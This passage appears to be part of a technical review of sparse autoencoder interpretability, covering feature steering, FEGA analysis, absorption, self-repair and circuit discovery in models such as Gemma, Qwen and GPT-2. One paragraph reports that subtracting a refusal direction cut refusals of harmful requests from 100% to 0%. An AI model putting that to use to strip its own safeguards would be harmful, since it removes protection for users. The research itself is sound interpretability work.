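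Sparse autoencoders did badly in the original results. The table compares their published scores on Gemma-2-9B with the scores Arad and colleagues got by keeping only features whose output scores were above various thresholds.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, re-run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
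| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the abstract is for filtered features relative to the published scores. In Arad and colleagues' own setup, the best filter raised the unfiltered score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain over the published score was present before they filtered any features.

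Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's. They also used a different judge model, and the two papers describe different ways of averaging. Suppose one reply gets 2 on all three ratings and another gets 2, 2 and 0. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, which gives 2 and 0, then averages these to get 1. Arad and colleagues average each rating across replies first, which gives 2, 2 and 1, then take the harmonic mean to get 1.5. For the same ratings, their method can never give a lower score than AxBench's.

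Comparisons with other methods need similar care. Arad and colleagues report that their layer-20 result is 90.7% of the best method's, but that figure compares it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and scored 0.602. ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, scored higher, at 0.630, and prompting the model scored 1.075. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all concepts.

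Wu and colleagues also tested whether features that are better at detecting a concept are also better at steering. They replaced each labelled feature with the one whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. On new texts, the chance that the feature activated more strongly on a text with the concept than on one without it rose from about 70% to 92%. This did not improve steering, and the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

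### Is the output score the right filter?

The output score relies on one prompt, so it can miss a feature that matters only in certain contexts. It also relies on a very large edit, and a feature that works well at moderate strength may have a different effect at ten times the highest activation. Finally, the score counts only tokens on the lens's list, but Lee and colleagues found that the lens misses most of the tokens that a clamped feature promotes.

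Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, dropped the list of tokens. They amplified each feature and measured the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the model's $k$ most likely next tokens. They favoured the features with the largest change in either direction, whatever tokens were involved. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. However, they sorted features into tiers, tested the tiers for steering and kept the best one for each autoencoder, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several results.

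They also compared 90 autoencoders to see whether those with more interpretable features steered better. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they used only the features selected by $C_k$, the correlation fell to about zero. These correlations are across whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than a less interpretable one in the same autoencoder.

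Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the output score more directly in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching their activations to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also had an output score above 0.001. On several forums' topics, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the AxBench results. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, who had expected activations alone to be a poor guide to effects.

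Jørgensen and Hansen's result seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, but the two studies selected features differently. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts that no single feature represents well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were also simpler, and prompting worked better on them too. A good label may therefore predict the effect of steering fairly well when the dictionary has a dedicated feature for the topic.

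The advantage of later layers does not depend on lens tokens. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), features for reasoning strategies gave poor control in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and strong control beyond layer 20.

Another recent proposal, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the usual activation statistics but adds features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, because an autoencoder may split one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons on two models, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5. Some of the added neighbours had unrelated labels. For example, the method added a feature for punctuation marks as a neighbour of one for medical test results. The method steers with large sets, so it can't show which features would work alone.

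### Features that read a number

An independent researcher fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B on replies written to match personality scores in the system prompt, such as a neuroticism of 0.90, and described the results on a forum in August 2026. Several features at the number's position followed the neuroticism score closely, with correlations of up to about 0.9, but steering with them produced little or no reliable change in behaviour.

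The researcher then built a direction from the difference between the model's activity on anxious and calm prompts, and adding it did change how neurotic the replies were. The number-tracking features were barely aligned with this direction, with a median alignment rank of 7,695 and none in the top 32. Features that distinguished anxious from calm text had a median rank of 70 and made up 11 of the top 32. A vector made from only the direction's eight largest features still changed the model's behaviour.

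The alignment figures partly reflect the method, because the second group of features and the direction both came from contrasts between anxious and calm text. The bigger problem is that the fine-tuning had not worked for neuroticism, as the correlation between the requested and expressed levels was −0.015 over 90 replies. If the requested number had no effect on behaviour, there was little reason to expect the features that represent it to have one. The experiment is still a clear example of a feature that represents an instruction without controlling the requested behaviour.

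Refusals were an exception to the split: features that detected harmful requests overlapped with the steering direction in 13 of the top 32 places. Adding the direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 90%, and subtracting it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%.

### Effects that change with strength

Testing a feature at only one steering strength can also give the wrong idea of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is active when the model says it is an AI without feelings. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity. Adding 500 units of the feature's direction lowered the share to 34%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to zero. Subtracting 1,000 also lowered it, to 3%. For comparison, the model's internal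 vector had an average length of about 1,600.

At a steering strength of +500, the model replaced the disclaimer with talk of "deep contemplation". But only 12 of 96 replies were free of repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering, and the usual test for broken text flagged none of the repetitive ones. Random directions of length 1,000 also reduced the variety of words by about a third, so some of the damage at high strengths is not specific to the chosen feature.

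A similar change in Gemma-2-2B left the text coherent. Subtracting 200 units of a disclaimer feature lowered the rate of disclaimers from 97% to 61%, and the model began to write as "we" in every reply. Such switches may be uncommon, since a search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think the search failed because Qwen's text was already breaking down by the time the change was strong enough to alter its style.

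### Amplifying within the normal range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested how much of a published steering effect remains when the feature's activation stays within the range the model reaches by itself. The feature, from Gemma-2-2B-IT, activates on names the model doesn't recognise, and earlier researchers had used it to make the model decline to answer questions. Che and Li asked the model about things it didn't recognise and counted how often it declined.

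| Edit | Where | Change in declined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Published steering | from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| Set to the value that steering reaches | last token of the name | +12.0 points |
| Set to a high but natural value | last token of the name | +1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |

Most of the drop from 46 to 1.5 points came with the move to a single token, and the rest came with the lower activation. Setting the feature to a natural value at all the original positions would show how much each change matters. The feature may already have been active on many of these names, which would leave little room to raise it.

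Copying activations between matched questions avoids this last problem. The model declined 27.7 percentage points more often for unknown names than for known ones. When Che and Li copied the feature's activation from an unknown name to a known one, they reproduced 12% of this difference. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, though with 148 pairs the estimates are imprecise. The method can detect larger effects, since setting a refusal direction, which did not come from a sparse autoencoder, to its average value on refused requests raised refusals by 29 percentage points.

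The published steering therefore shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction when enough of it is added. It doesn't show that the feature has this effect at its usual strength, or that the model would stop declining without it. Failed steering is equally limited evidence, because an experimenter may have looked for the wrong effect, as with "primary", or amplified a feature whose effect had already levelled off.

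Even a large effect at natural strength doesn't show that the model depends on a direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Che and Li defined a direction as the average difference in internal activity between unknown and known names. Copying the amount of this direction from unknown names to known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but copying it the other way removed only 7% of that difference. The model may have kept declining because other parts of its internal state carried the same information.

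## How one feature's effect varies between prompts

Experiments on features usually report an average effect over many prompts, which can hide effects that go in opposite directions. For example, a feature that raises a token's logit by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Cho and colleagues averaged changes in this way, so some features that seemed to have tiny effects in Gemma may have larger effects that cancel out.

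Kramár and colleagues measure cancellation as one minus the absolute value of the summed effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. This measure is 1 in the example, and would be 0.5 if the feature raised the logit on three-quarters of the prompts and lowered it on the others. They found frequent cancellation among model components, so they average the absolute values of the effects.

Cancellation between positive and negative scores can change which parts of a model seem important. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored the connections between components of GPT-2 Small on completing a sentence with the right name. They ranked the connections by the sum of their absolute scores, then again after letting scores within a prompt cancel. About 17% of the top 1% on one list were missing from the top 1% on the other. When they used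 the same ranking method on different prompts, only about 4% were missing.

Ignoring the signs also has a drawback, because a feature that always raises a logit by 2 gets the same score as one that raises it by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the feature. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering vectors with a positive average effect often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts.

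### Comparing a feature's effects

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to tell such cases apart, called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). The paper applied it to three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features. One uses the ReLU design, another uses TopK, and the third uses Matryoshka BatchTopK, a version of BatchTopK whose training also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the model's activity on their own.

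For each feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active. They deleted the feature from the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded how every logit changed compared with the full reconstruction. This gives one vector per prompt, with an entry for each of about 256,000 tokens. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, $v_i$. The agreement among $n$ directions is their average cosine similarity:

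$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and deleting a feature changes their logits by $(-2,\ 0)$ on one prompt, $(-4,\ -3)$ on another and $(0,\ -1)$ on a third. These vectors have lengths 2, 5 and 1, so their directions are $(-1,\ 0)$, $(-0.8,\ -0.6)$ and $(0,\ -1)$. The three pairs have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which gives

$$C = \frac{0.8 + 0 + 0.6}{3} \approx 0.47.$$

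No deletion raised either logit, but the agreement is still well short of the 0.80 that FEGA requires for one consistent direction. If a feature falls short, FEGA looks for other patterns in a fixed order:

- An axis: the effects lie close to one line but point both ways along it.
- Several directions: the effects form groups, each with its own consistent direction.
- A few dimensions: the effects vary, but a small number of directions, at most eight, account for most of them or for most of their variation around an average.

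A feature that raises a logit by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest would count as an axis. With 64 prompts, its agreement score is $-1/63$, about the same as for unrelated effects, so agreement alone would not reveal the pattern.

If no pattern fits, FEGA labels the feature diffuse when its effects clearly spread over many dimensions, and undefined otherwise.

### Features for facts and features for operations

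Hoang and colleagues asked whether the consistency of a feature's effect across prompts depends on the feature's role. They call features tied to fixed information value-like and features tied to an operation pointer-like. A feature for Paris concerns the same city in every prompt, whereas a feature that helps the model copy a word may do so whatever the word is. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) had already described features tied to operations, such as producing antonyms.

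To find fact features, they trained a mask, similar to the one in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, to change a city's country without changing other facts about the city. The mask selected 12,900 features in the ReLU autoencoder, 2,828 in TopK and 3,654 in Matryoshka. The ReLU set is about a fifth of the dictionary, so being selected is weak evidence that any one of these features matters by itself.

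They found operation features with four tasks:

- Copying: the prompt repeats a sequence of random words, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model must give the label for the group it sees.
- Rules: the model must apply a rule about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Translation: the model must translate a word after seeing several examples.

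Each task had 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, grouped into 1,000 families, each with a shared template or set of examples. Hoang and colleagues kept a feature if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. This left 4 to 78 features per task and autoencoder, none of which were also fact features.

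The total of 239 counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. The reported overlap implies that, in the TopK autoencoder, four of the five copying features were also among the nine labelling features. Translation accounts for 57 of the 239, and Hoang and colleagues treat it as a mixed case because it also requires vocabulary the model learned in training.

They then deleted each set of operation features at the last token, leaving the SAE error in place. As controls, they deleted 20 random sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength. Accuracy was 100% before any deletion. The table gives accuracy after deleting the operation features, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

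| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 cases. In the TopK autoencoder, removing nine selected features cut labelling accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine matched random features left it at 93.6%.

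The controls may not have closely matched the selected features in how often they were active. If Hoang and colleagues measured frequency on a task's prompts, few equally active features can have been left to use as controls, because the selection had already taken nearly every feature that was active on at least 90% of those prompts. A poor match could matter for the smallest gap, which was for ReLU on copying, but it could explain the largest gaps only if the controls were rarely active. The experiment also measures the features' combined effect, which can be much larger than the effect of any one of them.

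### How rare consistent directions are

The next table shows FEGA's results when Hoang and colleagues deleted the features one at a time. The first column of results combines all three autoencoders.

| Result | Operation features | Fact features, ReLU | Fact features, TopK | Fact features, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
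| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Axis or several directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Only 3 of the 239 operation features had one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues describe the effects of operation features as predominantly diffuse, which is true of 74 of the 80 features with a defined pattern. But those 74 are less than a third of all operation features, and the 159 without a defined pattern might have weaker patterns that FEGA's rules don't cover.

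Among fact features with enough data, 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in TopK and 6 of 1,750 in Matryoshka pushed the output in a consistent direction. That is about 0.2% overall, compared with 1.3% of operation features. Only three operation features were consistent, and two of those come from overlapping sets and could be the same feature, so there are too few cases to show that operation features are more consistent. The results don't support the natural expectation that a feature for a fixed fact pushes the output in a fixed direction.

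Fact features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Among those with enough data, 14% did in the ReLU autoencoder, 36% in TopK and 30% in Matryoshka. Hoang and colleagues suggest that deleting a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

Part of this difference may come from the number of prompts. Eight effects cannot span more than eight dimensions, which FEGA still counts as "a few". A feature with exactly eight usable prompts can therefore pass even if all its effects are perpendicular to one another. Many fact features were rarely active, so some may have passed this way. Operation features were active on nearly every prompt of their task, so they did not have this advantage.

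### What the labels can miss

FEGA labels a feature "insufficient evidence" if deleting it had a measurable effect on fewer than eight prompts, or if more than 30% of the measured effects were practically zero. A feature that was active on only seven prompts would get this label even if it changed the model's answer on all of them, so the label does not mean "no effect". The label applies to 45% of the fact features, so the percentages above describe only the more frequently active ones.

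FEGA's cut-off for a consistent direction is also strict. Suppose each of a feature's effects has a cosine of 0.8 with a shared direction and otherwise varies at random. The agreement between two effects is then $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which is below the cut-off, although steering along the shared direction might work quite well.

Because the measure covers the whole vocabulary, many small random changes can hide a large consistent one. If every deletion lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1 and moves each of the other 256,000 logits by 0.01 up or down at random, the random part has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{256{,}000} \approx 5.1$. The agreement is then about $1/(1 + 25.6) \approx 0.04$, so FEGA would not detect the consistent drop in "Paris", the one effect that matters to a researcher studying questions about France.

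Very small effects pose another problem because FEGA divides each effect by its length, which gives them all the same weight. It discards only effects shorter than a trillionth of a logit. When Hoang and colleagues checked their calculations, they ran the model in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. If they did the same in the main experiment, rounding errors could have scattered the directions of tiny effects. This is a real risk because Cho and colleagues found such tiny effects for most single-token features in this model.

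The results also come from one layer of one model, on highly structured prompts. Hoang and colleagues measured effects only on the logits, and they note that a feature with diffuse effects on the logits may still have a simple effect in the layers just after it.

### Consistent effects on what?

A feature can affect different tokens in different prompts but still have a consistent effect on the task. Suppose deleting a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the model should copy "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when it should copy "car". The two effects are perpendicular, so their agreement is zero, but the right answer's logit falls by 2 each time. Hoang and colleagues selected operation features because they were active across many different answers, so the direction of their effects was likely to vary somewhat. Measuring the change in the right answer's logit on each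 prompt would show whether these features affect the task consistently despite that variation.

In a multiple-choice question, a feature that always raises the logit of "A" by 1 helps when A is the right answer and hurts when the same options are reordered so that A is wrong. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested 55 features in two Gemma 3 models. They chose features that predicted errors and seemed not to depend on the format of the question. They deleted or amplified one feature at a time, or set it to its mean, and measured the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

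When Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited features on the text of the answer options, the margin changed by −0.005 on average, but the average size of a change, ignoring its sign, was 0.216. The average combines many features and mixes deletion with amplification, which would normally have opposite effects, so this contrast doesn't by itself show that any feature is inconsistent. A better test is whether the effect of the same edit keeps its sign when the options appear in another order or the prompt has another format. The researchers could not distinguish the chosen features from random ones on this test. The edits to the answer options also rarely changed the model's choice. Of 20,170 edits, 19 corrected a wrong answer and 19 made a right answer wrong.

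Rewording a prompt can weaken a feature's effect even if the feature stays active. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features in GPT-2 Small that respond to particular names, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Deleting one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right answer by about 0.7 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and hardly at all otherwise. That difference is easy to predict from what activates the feature. But on reworded prompts, the effects of deletion fell substantially even where the features' activations did not.

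Some features may take on a different meaning in each text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined features of Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of these features come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

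Sun and colleagues steered a model towards one or the other of a pair of features and asked a judge model which feature's activating examples the generated text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. A feature's effect was therefore easy to recognise from its activations in the same text but hard to recognise from its activations in other texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each feature has one fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to identify.

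## Redundant features and the deletion of groups

The effects of deleting features separately don't always add up to the effect of deleting them together. For example, suppose features $a$ and $b$ each have an activation of 1, and the output is either $\max(a, b)$ or $\min(a, b)$.

| Features present | Output if max | Output if min |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

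Deleting either feature alone leaves the maximum unchanged but lowers the minimum by 1, so each feature appears to account for all of the minimum. The two single effects add up to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the minimum, but deleting both features lowers either output by 1.

Restoring features to a model that lacks both gives the opposite result. Adding $a$ alone raises the maximum from 0 to 1 but leaves the minimum at 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this asymmetry in circuits of larger components. When every part of a chain must work, disrupting one part at a time identifies all of them, but restoring one part at a time identifies only the output.

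### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a joint effect among the features that produce it. Imagine adding the features one by one in a random order and recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

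Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. For the maximum, $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. For the minimum, these two contributions are swapped, so the value is again 0.5. The values always add up to the joint effect, but they don't show whether the features are substitutes or have an effect only together.

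They also require many model runs. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which means 65,536 runs for 16 features and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300. Averaging over 1,000 random orders of 300 features would still take about 300,000 runs, compared with 300 for deleting each feature once.

Some methods avoid this computation by making assumptions about how features combine. *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based method for finding redundant features, assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will also add nothing to a larger one. This assumption holds for the maximum but not for the minimum, where $a$ adds nothing alone but adds 1 once $b$ is present.

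Another shortcut is to calculate Shapley values for a simpler function than the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from features in GPT-2 Small, then calculated each feature's Shapley value for the probe. They compared these values with how much steering each feature changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the Shapley value and the size of the steering effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The Shapley values did not predict the direction of the steering effects.

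These results don't show how well Shapley values of the model's own output would do. With a linear probe, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. This value doesn't depend on the other features, so it can't reveal redundancy in the language model.

### Splitting and absorption

Redundancy can come from the sparse autoencoder as well as from the language model. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with an uppercase "L". A classifier for the letter L improved markedly when it could use both features instead of one, but a second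 feature barely helped for the letter N.

Deleting one of the two L features removes information about the letter from some words and leaves it in others, so the deletion's average effect understates how much the model uses that information. The two features don't replace each other on any one token. If the parts of a split concept are active on the same token, deleting one removes only part of the concept there. This would fit Cho and colleagues' finding that deleting single features had smaller effects in autoencoders that allowed more active features.

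Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short". A feature for forms of "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

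In one experiment, a model had to name the first letter of a word. Deleting the "short" feature hurt the model's answer far more than deleting any other feature. When the direction for the letter S was first removed from that feature, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred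 only with another.

Deleting the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" therefore has no effect, even though the model uses the first letter. Averaging only over tokens where the feature is active, as Cho and colleagues did, would miss this. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has by far the largest effect.

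### What the error and the later layers keep

Information can also survive in the SAE error after features are deleted. In Pythia-70M, the small model used for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the errors held 1 to 15% of the variance. Removing the errors from the residual stream badly disrupted the model, while removing those from attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. So a small share of the variance can matter a great deal, although this test doesn't show whether the errors contain copies of particular features.

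The remaining source is self-repair, in which later parts of the model make up for the loss of an earlier part. Researchers first studied it by deleting attention heads and whole layers. In 2023, experiments on GPT-2 Small revealed "backup" heads that became more important after the main heads for the name task were deleted. The same year, researchers at DeepMind found similar compensation between layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect.

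Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads matter. Deleting the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues deleted the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response had offset part of the loss.

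Self-repair need not be a reaction to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose that later components already oppose an earlier signal in the intact model, and that deletion merely stops the opposition. They studied four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the answer, then varied the signal from those neurons gradually instead of only deleting it. They describe a later component's contribution to the answer as

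$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. If a component has an own contribution of 0.2 and a $\gamma$ of −1.2, it contributes −1.0 in the intact model and 0.2 once the signal is gone. It seems to come to the rescue by 1.2 logits, but its rule never changed.

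Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The share of opposing components may differ elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only components whose output weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. The model's final rescaling, an older explanation for how the model makes up for lost signals, accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

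This distinction affects what a small deletion effect means. In the earlier "Paris" example, later layers cancelled most of a feature's direct effect and left only 0.3 logits. If those layers respond in proportion to the feature, 0.3 is its net contribution. If a backup starts working only after the feature is gone, the intact model may depend on the feature for much more than the 0.3 logits measured by deletion. Reducing the feature in steps can distinguish the two cases, because a proportional response begins with the smallest reduction.

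The GPT-2 backups seem to respond more in proportion to the deletion than by switching on. They already contributed to the answer in the intact model, and their contribution grew as Gong and colleagues deleted more of the main heads. These experiments concern attention heads and neurons, not sparse autoencoder features. But those heads and neurons read the residual stream that a feature writes to, so they could respond to the feature's deletion in the same way.

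### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

The name features that Munigety studied in May 2026 seem to show redundancy directly. They come from a small autoencoder with 1,024 features for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small at the final position of each prompt. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Deleting such a feature matters only when its name is the answer, and for the ten most selective features, the average drop on those prompts was 0.67 logits.

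Munigety then deleted several features together and averaged over all prompts.

| Features deleted | Average preference for the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Deleting 15 features lowered the preference by 0.38 logits, less than the 0.67 for a single feature. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task, but the two figures are averages over different prompts. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so each one matters on roughly a sixteenth of the prompts. If their effects added up, deleting all ten would lower the overall average by $10 \times 0.67 / 16 \approx 0.42$, close to the measured drop of 0.39.

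The first ten deletions therefore show almost no redundancy among the name features. Each name's feature supplies less than a fifth of the preference on its own prompts, and the rest comes from elsewhere. The last five features are harder to explain, since five more names with typical effects would have lowered the average by another 0.21. These features may duplicate names already covered, or they may have little effect. The accuracy figures are even weaker evidence about redundancy, because a single error in 64 prompts would give 98.4%, and accuracy was already at that level after one deletion.

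The rest of the preference probably doesn't come from the SAE error, since the full autoencoder reproduces 99.7% of the variance at this position. The 15 name features reproduce only 30.7%, so other features could account for the remaining preference. Munigety found some likely candidates by testing names that were not in the training prompts. Three features that had not stood out before were the most active for these names, and one of them responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate alike. Later attention heads may also copy the name again from earlier in the sentence. Deleting the general name features together with the specific ones would test the first explanation, and blocking those heads would test the second.

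The results also show that selectivity can be a poor measure of importance. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when it was the wrong one, but deleting it caused a loss of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and deleting it caused a loss of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of deletion was −0.56. With so few features, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the negative relationship could be due to chance.

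### From single features to circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced the main method for studying features as a group in 2024. It treats every feature, and every SAE error, as a node in the model's computation. A node's importance is its indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{node set to its value on } x_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

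For example, $x_{\text{clean}}$ could be "The teacher", $x_{\text{patch}}$ "The teachers", and $m$ the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for singular nouns has a large indirect effect if setting it to its value on "The teachers" makes "are" more likely.

To build a circuit, the researchers estimated each node's indirect effect, mostly with integrated gradients, and averaged it over many pairs of prompts. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold. They then used a similar estimate for the connections between nodes and kept the strongest.

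The group as a whole then has to pass two tests. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness compares a circuit's score with the scores of the full model and of the model with every node set to its average. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully averaged model 0.2 and the circuit 2.3, faithfulness is $(2.3 - 0.2)/(3.0 - 0.2) = 0.75$. Completeness is tested by calculating the same ratio for the rest of the model, with the circuit averaged out. A ratio near zero means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

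In Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison overstates the circuits' advantage, because some of their nodes are SAE errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number. The test also left the first two layers intact. One of the circuits that the researchers examined in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21.

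The completeness result is more relevant to redundancy. Replacing the activations of only a few nodes with their averages removed the model's ability to do the task, even with every SAE error left in place. So for this behaviour, neither the errors nor the remaining features were an adequate substitute for the circuit.

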